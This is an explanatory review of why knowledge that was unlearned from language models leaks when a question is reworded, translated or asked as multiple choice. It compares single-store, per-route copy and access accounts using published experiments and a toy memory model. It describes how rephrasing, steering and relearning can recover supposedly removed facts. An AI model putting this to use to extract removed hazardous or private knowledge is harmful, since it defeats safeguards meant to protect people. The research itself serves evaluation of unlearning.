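# Is a fact stored once or once per way of asking? Two explanations of why unlearned knowledge leaks, and how to test them

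## What unlearning is, and how a forgotten fact comes back when asked differently

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove selected information from a trained model while keeping the rest of its abilities. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the information is usually private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers do this partly because privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand the deletion of their data, and a model may have memorized some of it during training. The surest method would be to retrain the model from scratch without that material, but this usually costs too much, so developers alter the finished model instead.

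*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict goal for unlearning, where the altered model should behave as if it had never seen the material. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses a looser definition that covers either eliminating or suppressing knowledge. Eliminating a fact changes what the model stores, while suppressing it stops the model from expressing a fact that is still there.

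The difference matters in practice because an unlearned model often fails on the question its developers used for unlearning, but gives the supposedly forgotten answer when someone asks in another way. Such answers are called leakage.

### One fact and the ways of asking for it

Researchers often write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Stephen King, year of birth, 1947). *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes triplets of this kind from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and uses a language model to turn each one into a set of questions. Triplets are convenient for researchers, but it is an open question whether anything inside a model corresponds to them.

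There are many ways to ask for Stephen King's birth year, an example Ye and colleagues also use. A completion prompt can begin "Stephen King was born in the year" for the model to continue. An open question can be "When was Stephen King born?" In a multiple-choice question with four years, the answer is a letter, so the model never has to produce "1947". The question can also be in another language, such as the German "In welchem Jahr wurde Stephen King geboren?" Or the year can be an intermediate step, as in "Who was president of the United States in the year Stephen King was born?" (Truman). Each of these is a query form. A retrieval route is the computation inside the model that leads from a query form to the answer.

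The two forms can be much more alike than that. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, describe models that learn capitals from plain statements, complete "The capital of X is" correctly, and fail after "- Capital of X:". We can't tell from the failure alone whether such a model learned the fact only weakly or never learned to retrieve it from a list entry. Changing the language has a similar effect. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught the model Qwen2.5-7B, in German, facts about invented authors. Before any unlearning, the model scored 90 out of 100 on German questions about them and 16 on the same questions in English.

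### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer updates the hidden state at each token by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

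Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own rule for which earlier tokens to read from. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, which yields one number for each of its neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats both attention heads and single neurons as units that add separable contributions to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

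Ye and colleagues adopt an account from earlier research of how the model arrives at "1947". In this account, attention first gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "King". MLP layers then add what the model has learned about the man, and later computation uses the result. Whether a multiple-choice question or one in German goes through the same stages still has to be tested.

Everything a model has stored is in its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The model computes its activations, including the hidden states, anew for each prompt. Unlearning by further training changes the weights.

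### Switching parts off and copying them across

Ablation, a common tool in work on stored facts, means switching off part of a model to see which answers disappear. Suppose a researcher sets the output of one attention head to zero and asks for King's birth year twice, once as an open question and once as multiple choice. If the model now fails only the open question, its route to that answer depended on the head. The multiple-choice route either didn't depend on it or had a substitute.

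*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for patching experiments, describes patching as taking an activation that one input produced, inserting it at the corresponding place during the model's run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Stephen King was born in the year" and saves the hidden state at "King". She then runs "Agatha Christie was born in the year" and overwrites the hidden state at "Christie" with the saved one. If the answer switches from 1890 to 1947, the copied state contained enough information to determine the year. Researchers can also patch between two query forms for the same fact. Jang and colleagues copied the hidden state just before the answer from a request that succeeded into one that failed, and the model then gave the right answer.

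Ablation finds the parts of a model that an answer needs, which may not be the places where patching can restore the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares attention heads that have the same number in different layers of a transformer for tabular data. For one head number, ablation had its largest effect in the first layer, while patching had its largest effect in layer 6.

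### Unlearning by further training

The developer starts with two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, such as the question "When was Stephen King born?" together with its answer. The retain set holds material the model should keep, perhaps facts about other novelists. Training then adjusts the weights to make a combined loss as small as possible. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, give the typical shape:

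forget loss + λ × retain loss

Here λ is the weight given to preservation. The retain loss is commonly the ordinary training loss, −log p(answer | prompt), which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent simply turns ordinary training around:

forget loss = log p(answer | prompt)

Minimizing this makes the answer improbable, but the logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient ascent keeps suppressing answers at nearly full strength even after the model has unlearned them, and that the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

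Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), builds in a brake. Let r be the answer's probability now, divided by its probability before unlearning:

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1 and the push equals that of gradient ascent. The push weakens as r shrinks. With β set to 1, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability receives only about 2 percent of the original push.

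Refusal training takes a different line and rewards a harmless reply:

forget loss = −log p("I don't know" | prompt)

A common variant, which Xiang and colleagues use, shows the model the refusal and the true answer side by side and trains it to prefer the refusal.

All three formulas concern a particular output after a particular prompt, and none of them includes the triplet. The objective therefore doesn't require forgetting to carry over from the open question to the multiple-choice one. If it does carry over, that is because of how the model happens to compute the two answers.

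### A leak, measured

A benchmark for scientific claims gives an unusually clean example of how little unlearning may carry over from one wording to another. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from published papers and wrote several questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. They split the questions into two halves that cover the same claims in the same formats and differ only in wording. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent plus a retain loss to make OLMo-3-7B unlearn the first half, then tested the model on both halves.

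| Questions about the same claims | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings in the forget set | 94.2% | 58.2% |
| Other wordings | 89.2% | 88.2% |

After unlearning, the model got 68 of 101 true/false questions wrong in the wordings it had trained on, and none of 101 wrong in other wordings. A model that had lost the claims would guess and get about half wrong. Getting two-thirds wrong looks more like a learned habit of giving the opposite answer to those particular sentences.

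Forgetting did spread in some of their other experiments. With Llama-3-8B and medical claims, NPO with a retain loss brought both halves down steeply. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also dropped from about 65 to 47, so some of the wider forgetting may be general damage to the model.

### Two explanations for the same scores

A fact could survive in one wording and vanish in another for at least two reasons. Perhaps the model stores King's birth year once, and unlearning only blocked the path from the open question to it, so the multiple-choice question can still reach it by another path. Or perhaps training stored the year in several places that serve different kinds of request, and unlearning erased only the copy that the open question uses. The scores for each query form would look the same in both cases.

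Partial leaks don't show which explanation is right either. When Xiang and colleagues unlearned in English the facts they had taught in German, the German score fell by 41 points from 90. A block that also affects some of the German questions would produce that drop, and so would overlapping copies.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is gone, either. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes a case in which the unlearning method NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low values, which is little evidence about whether the model still has the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studied ordinary forgetting, where a model learns new facts and stops answering questions about older ones. For facts the model had learned from repeated statements and could no longer give in answer to any test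 question, the original sentence kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training.

The right choice of forget set depends on which explanation is true. If the model stores a fact once and unlearning only blocks access to it, training on more wordings may only add more blocks. The developer should instead use examples, or a method, that change the stored record. If that works, the fact should become unavailable through every query form at once, including forms not used in training. If the model stores separate copies, training on a single form won't be enough, however thorough it is. The forget set then has to include examples for every copy, and the hard part is knowing how many there are.

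Tests can also mislead someone who must certify a removal. A blocked record can pass every test and still come back through a prompt nobody thought of, or after a little retraining. If there are separate copies, the tested ones may really be gone while others remain in forms the tests left out. Lizzo and Heck (2026) give an example of incomplete testing in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*. After unlearning in English, their Llama 3 model met the benchmark's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in its own script. They conclude that tests of this kind cannot certify deletion, though broader tests give better evidence.

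A developer can certify unlearning by vouching for the procedure instead of testing the model's answers. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) replays the original training run exactly, minus the deleted records. This works only if the developer recorded the run for that purpose from the start. Without such a record, a certificate has to rest on evidence from the finished model, and how strongly a passed test supports the certificate depends on how that model stores its facts.

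## The competing accounts and what each predicts

The view that a model stores each fact once grew out of research between 2020 and 2023 on how transformers recall facts. That research was not about leakage after unlearning, but the view is still the basis for hoping that one well-aimed change could remove a fact permanently.

### How researchers came to expect one store

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has the form of a lookup table:

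output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the hidden state at one token, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron has a key, which is a row of K, and a value, which is a row of V. The value is a fixed vector, and how much of it the neuron adds depends on how well x matches the key.

To see what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most. The students found a recognizable pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as TV shows.

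These are patterns in text, not facts. A key that responds to the last few words will treat "Stephen King was born in the year" and "When was Stephen King born?" as different inputs. Such a lookup table could therefore hold a fact under one key or several, and the 2020 result is consistent with either possibility.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. They wrote several fill-in sentences for each fact. For each sentence, they scored every neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal level in small steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They kept only the neurons that scored highly for many of the sentences, about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29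 percent on average.

The procedure assumes much of what people often cite it as evidence for, which is that different wordings share a store. Dai and colleagues supposed that the neurons holding a fact are the ones its wordings share, and they discarded the rest as noise. They would therefore have discarded any separate copy that served a single wording. The neurons they kept also can't fully account for the model's recall of the fact, since most of the answer's probability remained without them.

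Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the best-known version of the single-store view in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They use causal tracing, a form of patching. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the "Space Needle" tokens, which makes the model much less likely to give the correct answer. Then they patch in one hidden state from a normal run and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

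Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer from 27 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points. The MLP layers near that point mattered much more than the attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a subject and output what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then tested this by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer, and the model usually still gave the new answers when they reworded the prompt.

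Even this paper does not describe strictly one record per fact. It conjectures that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. It also notes that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from the same fact stated with the Space Needle first.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided recall into three steps. For "Stephen King was born in the year", they run as follows:

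1. Early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at "King" with many things about the man, whatever the prompt goes on to ask.
2. The words "was born in the year" pass information about the relation to the last token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the year from the enriched state at "King".

Switching off the early MLP updates at the name in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words that could be read from the name's hidden state by about 88 percent. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in the larger GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked the subject to the answer. Part of the fact therefore seems to be stored in the attention heads, which were supposed only to retrieve it.

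The enrichment step gives the shared-representation account a concrete mechanism. Because attention reads only from earlier tokens, the hidden state at "King" is identical in every prompt that starts with "Stephen King". If other query forms also produce a similar state at the name, they all retrieve the fact through it, so changing what the MLP layers add there should change every answer.

Later work has located the store in different places without settling the question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the editing method to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models of the Qwen family store factual associations more in attention than in MLP layers. The strongest recent support for a shared stage comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), in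 which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a person or place even when the name is misspelled, given as an acronym or written in another language.

The early experiments mostly used incomplete sentences and rewordings of them as prompts, so they show only that similar prompts can draw on the same parts of a model.

### A copy for each kind of request

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) propose that a model behaves more as if it had a separate database for each kind of task, such as open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false. They reject the comparison with a single database, in which every query for a fact reads the same entry.

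They also spell out what would count as evidence of a separate copy. It would be a set of neurons and attention heads with three properties:

- **Necessary:** without the set, the model can no longer give the fact in that query form.
- **Sufficient:** the researchers replace the subject's name with placeholders, patch in the set's activations from a normal run, and the answer comes back.
- **Specific:** the set matters little for the same fact in other forms, or for other facts in the same form.

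They report finding such sets in four models. It is unclear why training would produce these sets. One possibility they leave open is that it depends on the formats in which the training text presents a fact.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, take the idea further. They argue that for many facts, the neurons involved depend on the query, so even two wordings of the same fill-in sentence can rely on different neurons. But they also find that attention selects which neurons contribute to an answer. This finding is close to the access account and shows how easily the two explanations can overlap.

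A model could store several interchangeable copies of a fact, rather than one for each route. It might, for instance, have King's birth year in layer 12 and again in layer 20, with either copy enough to answer any question about it. Chen and colleagues point to earlier research on neurons that redundantly encode the same fact, which would be an example. Elhelo and colleagues caution that their own sets don't show how many copies of a fact a model has, within one query form or across several.

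Interchangeable copies don't explain leakage between query forms. If a developer erases only one of two such copies, the model still answers every form of the question, including the one in the forget set, and once she erases both it answers none. This redundancy can make unlearning or an ablation fail outright, but for the model to fail the open question and still answer the multiple-choice one, the copies have to serve different routes.

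### One store with separate ways in and out

On the access account, the model stores the fact once, but each query form needs a working route to it. A route can fail because the model doesn't turn the question into something that retrieves the fact, or because it retrieves the fact but doesn't put it in the required form, such as a year, a letter or a German sentence.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates having a fact from reaching it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it in at least one of two tests that show the original encyclopedia text leading up to it. It *knows* the fact if it answers all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (who did what, and what was done by whom). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first.

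Those definitions concern only answers, so the gap has two possible explanations. The fact may be stored once and be hard to retrieve, or the model may have a copy that it uses for encyclopedia-like text and none that it uses for questions.

Jang and colleagues have evidence that favors the access account. They first had a model practice five ways of asking, using one set of countries, and then taught it the capitals of new countries through plain statements alone. The model completed "- Capital of X:" correctly for 97.7 percent of the new countries tested, although it had never seen that form in either stage. A model without the practice got none right. Practice with false capitals also raised the score, to about 64 percent. The practice didn't contain the new facts, so it can't have supplied copies of them. The model must have carried over something about answering requests of that kind.

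### A memory small enough to compute by hand

A toy example shows precisely how storing a fact once differs from storing it twice. Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix in an MLP layer as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The memory is a matrix W, and multiplying W by a key vector returns a value vector. In a model, the key would be the representation of the question that the earlier layers compute.

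Let k₁ be the key for the open question "When was Stephen King born?" and k₂ the key for the German version. Both have length 1. Their cosine, c = k₁ · k₂, measures how similar they are: it is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones. Let v be the value that leads to the answer "1947". The memory should return it for both questions:

W k₁ = v and W k₂ = v

Many matrices do this. The natural choice is the smallest, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum. Since v is the only value the memory has to return, that matrix has the form W = v aᵀ: it multiplies a key by a fixed vector a to get a number, then scales v by that number. The number has to be 1 for both keys. The shortest a that achieves this treats the two keys alike and contains nothing else, so a = s(k₁ + k₂) for some number s. Then a · k₁ = s(1 + c), which has to equal 1, so s = 1/(1 + c) and

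W = v(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ / (1 + c)

Now erase the fact through the open question alone:

W′ = W(I − k₁k₁ᵀ)

The bracket removes the part of any incoming key that points along k₁. The open question then returns nothing, since W′k₁ = W(k₁ − k₁) = 0. For the German question,

W′k₂ = W(k₂ − c k₁) = v − c v = (1 − c) v

A fraction 1 − c of the answer remains. This edit is also the smallest change to W that removes the answer to the open question. Gradient descent on that question alone reaches the same matrix, because each step changes W only along k₁.

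In two dimensions one can follow the numbers. Set k₁ = (1, 0), and compare two similar keys with two that have little in common:

| | c = 0.9 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| German key k₂ | (0.9, 0.436) | (0.1, 0.995) |
| Vector a before erasure | (1, 0.229) | (1, 0.905) |
| Vector a after erasure | (0, 0.229) | (0, 0.905) |
| Answer left on the open question | 0 | 0 |
| Answer left on the German question | 0.1 | 0.9 |

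With c = 0.9, the memory behaves as the shared-representation account predicts, and erasing the fact in English nearly removes it in German. With c = 0.1, erasing it in English barely affects the German answer. With c = 0, the formula becomes W = v k₁ᵀ + v k₂ᵀ, which is two copies added together, and the erasure deletes one of them. The memory is the same kind of matrix in the same place in all three cases. The two accounts describe the ends of a scale, and neither describes the memory well at c = 0.5. It may be more useful to ask how much the keys overlap than how many places a model stores a fact in.

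The same number, c, also determines how much of what the model learns through one question carries over to another. If the model learns the year only through the open question, then W = v k₁ᵀ, and the German question returns c v. If a developer erases the fact completely and someone then reteaches it in English, a share c of it also comes back in German.

Jang and colleagues found that, just before the answer, hidden states for different request forms were more similar in their practiced model than in the unpracticed one. In the toy memory, that would correspond to a higher c. What the access account describes as opening a route to a stored fact may therefore be the same change as merging what would otherwise be two copies.

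Real models are more complicated, partly because a memory holds many facts whose keys also overlap. Suppose the two King keys have a cosine of 0.9 mainly because the model produces similar keys for all questions about authors. A method that protects facts about other authors will avoid changing the memory's response to the part these keys share, so much less of the forgetting will carry over to the German question than 0.9 suggests. Meng and colleagues' editing method makes this kind of correction, using keys computed from a sample of Wikipedia text.

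A developer could also try to force the unlearning to transfer by subtracting more than it takes to bring the open question's output to zero. With c = 0.1, she would have to subtract ten times v k₁ᵀ from W before the German answer disappeared. That would change the open question's output to −9v, and it would also subtract v from the output for a question about another author whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with k₁. Unlearning by gradient ascent is prone to this kind of damage because it has no built-in stopping point.

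### The same scores with the memory untouched

So far the unlearning has changed W. Now leave W alone and change only what comes after it.

Suppose the open question and the German one produce exactly the same key, so they share the store completely. Each question's route then multiplies the result retrieved from memory by its own number, which is normally 1. Unlearning sets the open question's number to 0, so the model fails that question but still answers the German one perfectly. Forgetting hasn't transferred at all, as one would expect if the fact were stored in two fully separate copies, even though there is only one store and it is intact.

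If unlearning instead lowers the score of the token "1947" at the last step, whatever the prompt, the model fails both questions and forgetting transfers completely. Nothing has been erased, and the result would be the same if the model had two separate copies, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the developer had found and erased a single shared record.

Transfer of forgetting can therefore take any value under either storage arrangement, depending on where unlearning changes the model. We can't conclude from high transfer that a fact is gone, or from low transfer that the model stores several copies of it.

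A crude block that just stops the model from producing "1947" leaves traces in the model's other answers. The model can still choose the right letter in a multiple-choice question about King's birth year, and it can still work out that Truman was president when King was born. But it can't say when India became independent, because that was also in 1947. A block that covers everything about King's birth, including multiple-choice questions, would be much harder to distinguish from erasure using the model's answers.

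In the toy memory, learning and forgetting both spread by the same factor c, so a large mismatch between them suggests that unlearning changed something besides the store. Xiang and colleagues' German facts may be such a case. Teaching them in German left the English score low, but unlearning them in English cut the German score by nearly half. This is only suggestive, because test scores don't change in proportion to what a memory returns, but a habit of refusing that spread from English to German would explain the mismatch more easily than the overlap of keys does.

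### What the accounts predict

To separate the accounts, a researcher needs tests that a block can't imitate, or several tests that a single block can't satisfy together.

Editing a fact is more informative than erasing it, because a block can suppress "1947" but can't supply a new year. If a researcher uses the open question to teach the model that King was born in 1950, and the model then picks 1950 in a multiple-choice question, the two question formats probably rely on some shared representation of the fact.

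Localization is hard to interpret because both accounts predict parts of the model that only one query form needs. On the copies account, these parts contain the fact, while on the access account they belong to that form's own route to it. The parts of a route should normally serve many facts, so a part that matters for only one fact in one form suggests a copy, which is why Elhelo and colleagues impose their specificity condition. Such evidence isn't conclusive, because a route could also depend on something peculiar to one fact, such as an unusual name.

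A relearning test distinguishes the accounts best when the retraining data leave out the forgotten fact. Suppose a model has stopped answering open questions about King, and someone retrains it on open questions about other authors. If the model can then give King's birth year, the fact was stored all along. If it still can't, the result is less clear, because the retraining may not have affected whatever was blocking the answer.

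The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. A real model may fall between the columns, as the toy memory does for intermediate values of c, and its position may vary from fact to fact.

| Test | Shared representation | Route-specific copies | Access | Interchangeable copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning:** teach a fact through one form | It works in every form the model can already handle | It works only in that form until training covers the others | It works in another form once the model has practiced that form, even on other facts | It works in every form the model can already handle |
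| **Localization:** ablate parts that hold the fact or lead to it | Ablating the store removes the fact from all forms | Ablating one copy removes it from one form | Ablating the store affects all forms; ablating a route affects one | Ablating one copy changes little; ablating all of them affects every form |
| **Editing:** write in a new answer through one form | All forms give the new answer | Other forms keep the old answer | All working routes give the new answer if the edit reaches the store | The old answer can persist in any form until the edit reaches every copy |
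| **Transfer of forgetting:** unlearn through one form | High, if unlearning changes the store | Low for forms outside the forget set | Anything from none to full, depending on where the block sits | High if unlearning reaches every copy; otherwise even the trained form may recover |
| **Relearning:** retrain briefly after unlearning | Reteaching an erased fact through one form restores it in all | Reteaching it restores only that form | Practice on other facts can reopen the route | Restoring one copy restores all forms |

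## Checking whether a fact is missing or only out of reach

When a model fails one form of a question, a researcher should first find out whether the model contains the fact at all. She can give it help that contains no information about the fact, such as practice answering that form of question about other facts, or a hidden state copied from a question about something else. If the right answer then appears far more often than chance, it must have come from the model's weights. If it doesn't, the fact may be missing, or the help may have been the wrong kind.

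### Teaching the form before the fact

For their practice experiment, Jang and colleagues invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They used half for practice and half as the new facts. Two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, differed only in their practice data. One copy's data contained only statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other's also gave each capital in a key-value line, a question, a dialogue and a command. Both copies then received identical training on the new facts, each of which appeared about eleven times, always as a statement.

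The table shows how often each model produced the right capital for 300 of the new countries, averaged over eight training runs. Apart from the statement in the top row, neither model had seen any of these forms in training.

| Request | Practiced statements only | Practiced five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
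| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models had learned the new facts equally well, as far as Jang and colleagues could measure. The model without practice still answered none of the list requests after four times as many training updates on the facts.

How the request ended mattered most. Changing the colon in the list request to "is" raised the unpracticed model's score from 0 to 94.8 percent. The two forms that practice barely improved, "X capital:" and "X's capital is", share no pair of adjacent tokens with any of the practiced forms.

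This suggested that the difference lay in the hidden state at the last token before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced that state in the list request with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Inserting a random state of the same size had no effect, nor did swapping the state at the country's name.

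The copied state might have contained the answer, so the researchers also copied a state from a statement about a different country. The model still gave the right capital for X 95.1 percent of the time. States from prompts about currencies and populations worked nearly as well. Most of the effect came from a single direction, the difference between the states after "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this difference to the list request's state raised accuracy to 92.1 percent, and a direction taken from birth-year facts worked almost as well for capitals. Adding a direction to a hidden state is called steering, and researchers have also used it to recover unlearned facts.

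None of this help contained the capital of X, so the model must already have stored the capital when it failed the list request. In the toy memory, the swap replaces the list request's key with one close to k₁, the key under which the model learned the fact. Practice teaches the model to produce a key closer to k₁ by itself.

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues intervened only while the model was learning. They kept the training sentences the same, but for most of them they pushed the model's state before the capital toward its state for a list, key-value or question request. They then tested the model without pushes. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form whose state they had never used, rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, compared with 10 percent when the pushes were random. This result is harder to interpret than the swap because the model learned each capital under several different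 states. It may have stored one entry that many requests can reach, or one entry for each state.

The experiments cover models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the results for the larger ones are less clear. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3 percent of the list requests without any practice, and the reverse swap lowered its accuracy on statements only to 55 percent, so it probably had other ways to reach the facts.

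A more basic limit is that the training never presented the tested facts in more than one form, so the model had little opportunity to store a separate copy for each form. The results show that a model can recall a fact in a given form without a copy specific to that form. But a model trained on biographies, lists and quiz questions that give Stephen King's birth year may still have stored several copies of it.

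### How much practice a form needs

The practice doesn't have to cover many facts. When Jang and colleagues wrote 1 percent of the new facts in the five forms, the model answered 12.2 percent of list requests about facts it had seen only in statements. With 20 percent, it answered 74.4 percent. When they instead reworded 5 percent of the facts as other statements, it answered only 0.3 percent, so varied wording isn't enough if it leaves out the kind of request that fails.

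*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) derives how such practice could work in a model simple enough for proofs. The model first learns facts from sentences such as "[person] was born in [place]". The relation has R interchangeable phrases ("was born in", "hails from" and so on), and each common fact appears with K of them, chosen at random. The model comes to need the phrase as a cue, so it fails when a question gives only the person and a marker for the question format.

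Fine-tuning on M questions then teaches the format marker to activate the same neurons as the phrases. The format becomes a substitute for the missing cue, and this also works for facts that the fine-tuning never mentioned. For it to work reliably, the format has to become connected to enough of the phrases under which the model learned its facts. With enough questions, the error on the unmentioned facts is at most

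R × exp(−M K² / 2R²)

Suppose there are 50 phrases and each common fact appeared with five of them. With 1,000 practice questions the bound is about 34 percent, and with 2,000 it is about 0.2 percent. Doubling the number of phrases per fact lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the number of questions. Xu and Chen also prove that when M × K is too small compared with R, the error can't fall below a fixed level. The model then has the facts but can't produce them when asked.

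The proof assumes a single layer and token vectors that don't overlap. In experiments with a full GPT-2 trained from scratch on films and their directors, accuracy on films left out of the fine-tuning rose with both M and K, as predicted.

### Facts that large models can complete but not recall

Researchers outside the companies can't swap hidden states in GPT-5 or control what it learned, so Calderon and colleagues gave the help through the prompt. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each. They asked every question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. One way to test whether a model has encoded the fact that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club is to give it the article up to the club's name and let it continue.

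The frontier models encoded nearly all the facts but often couldn't recall them without reasoning first. Facts from rarely visited pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most visited.

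The definitions may exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test would encode 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent, even if every kind of question were equally hard for it. The counting rule alone can therefore create a gap, though probably a smaller one than this, because results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent.

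Letting the models reason before they answer gives better evidence. In models built to do this, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Since these facts don't need several steps of deduction, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model reach facts it already has.

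That supports the claim that the facts are somewhere in the weights. But an encoding test shows only that the model can retrieve a fact in one way, and the model could have a separate copy of the fact for encyclopedia-like text. Reasoning could help by using that copy, if the model writes a few sentences about Oasis that resemble the article and then continues them.

One of their results does count against copies tied to exact wording, which should make answers differ when a question is reworded. They asked each question once in words close to the article and once in more natural words, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This doesn't rule out copies for broader kinds of request, such as open questions as a whole, because those wouldn't produce a difference between the two wordings.

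### Reversed questions

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on facts in one order failed to produce them in the other, even when the training data included other people whose facts appeared in both orders. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each. The largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked with the description, but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked with the name. After training on sentences that began with the name instead, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when asked with the description.

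The toy memory shows why such a fact can be in the weights and still be unavailable in reverse. Let a be the vector for Uriah Hawthorne and b the vector for his composition, both of length 1 and unrelated to each other. Training on the name first gives

W = b aᵀ, so W a = b, but W b = b (a · b) = 0

The matrix stores the link between a and b, and transposing it would recover a from b, since Wᵀ b = a. But a transformer uses its weights in only one direction, so it needs a second entry, a bᵀ, to answer the reversed question. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer, where training on one order leaves the weights needed for the reverse order at zero.

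Some training methods do enable a model to answer reversed questions, for example by hiding parts of a sentence and having the model reconstruct them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what such training changes inside the model. With this method, Gemma-3 4B correctly answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero.

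They then compared the MLP activations just before the answer. A simple linear classifier could not tell whether a change in activations was from a fact to its own reverse or to an unrelated fact, which suggests that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately. However, they tested only for linear relationships. The activations for a fact and its reverse also precede different answers, so these activations would differ somewhat even if both came from one record.

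Calderon and colleagues infer instead that models have the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it in one of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. But when the models could choose from several options, none of the 13 did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine did better.

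The toy memory suggests another explanation. If the options include Uriah Hawthorne, the model can use the forward entry alone to look up what it knows about each person and check which result matches the question.

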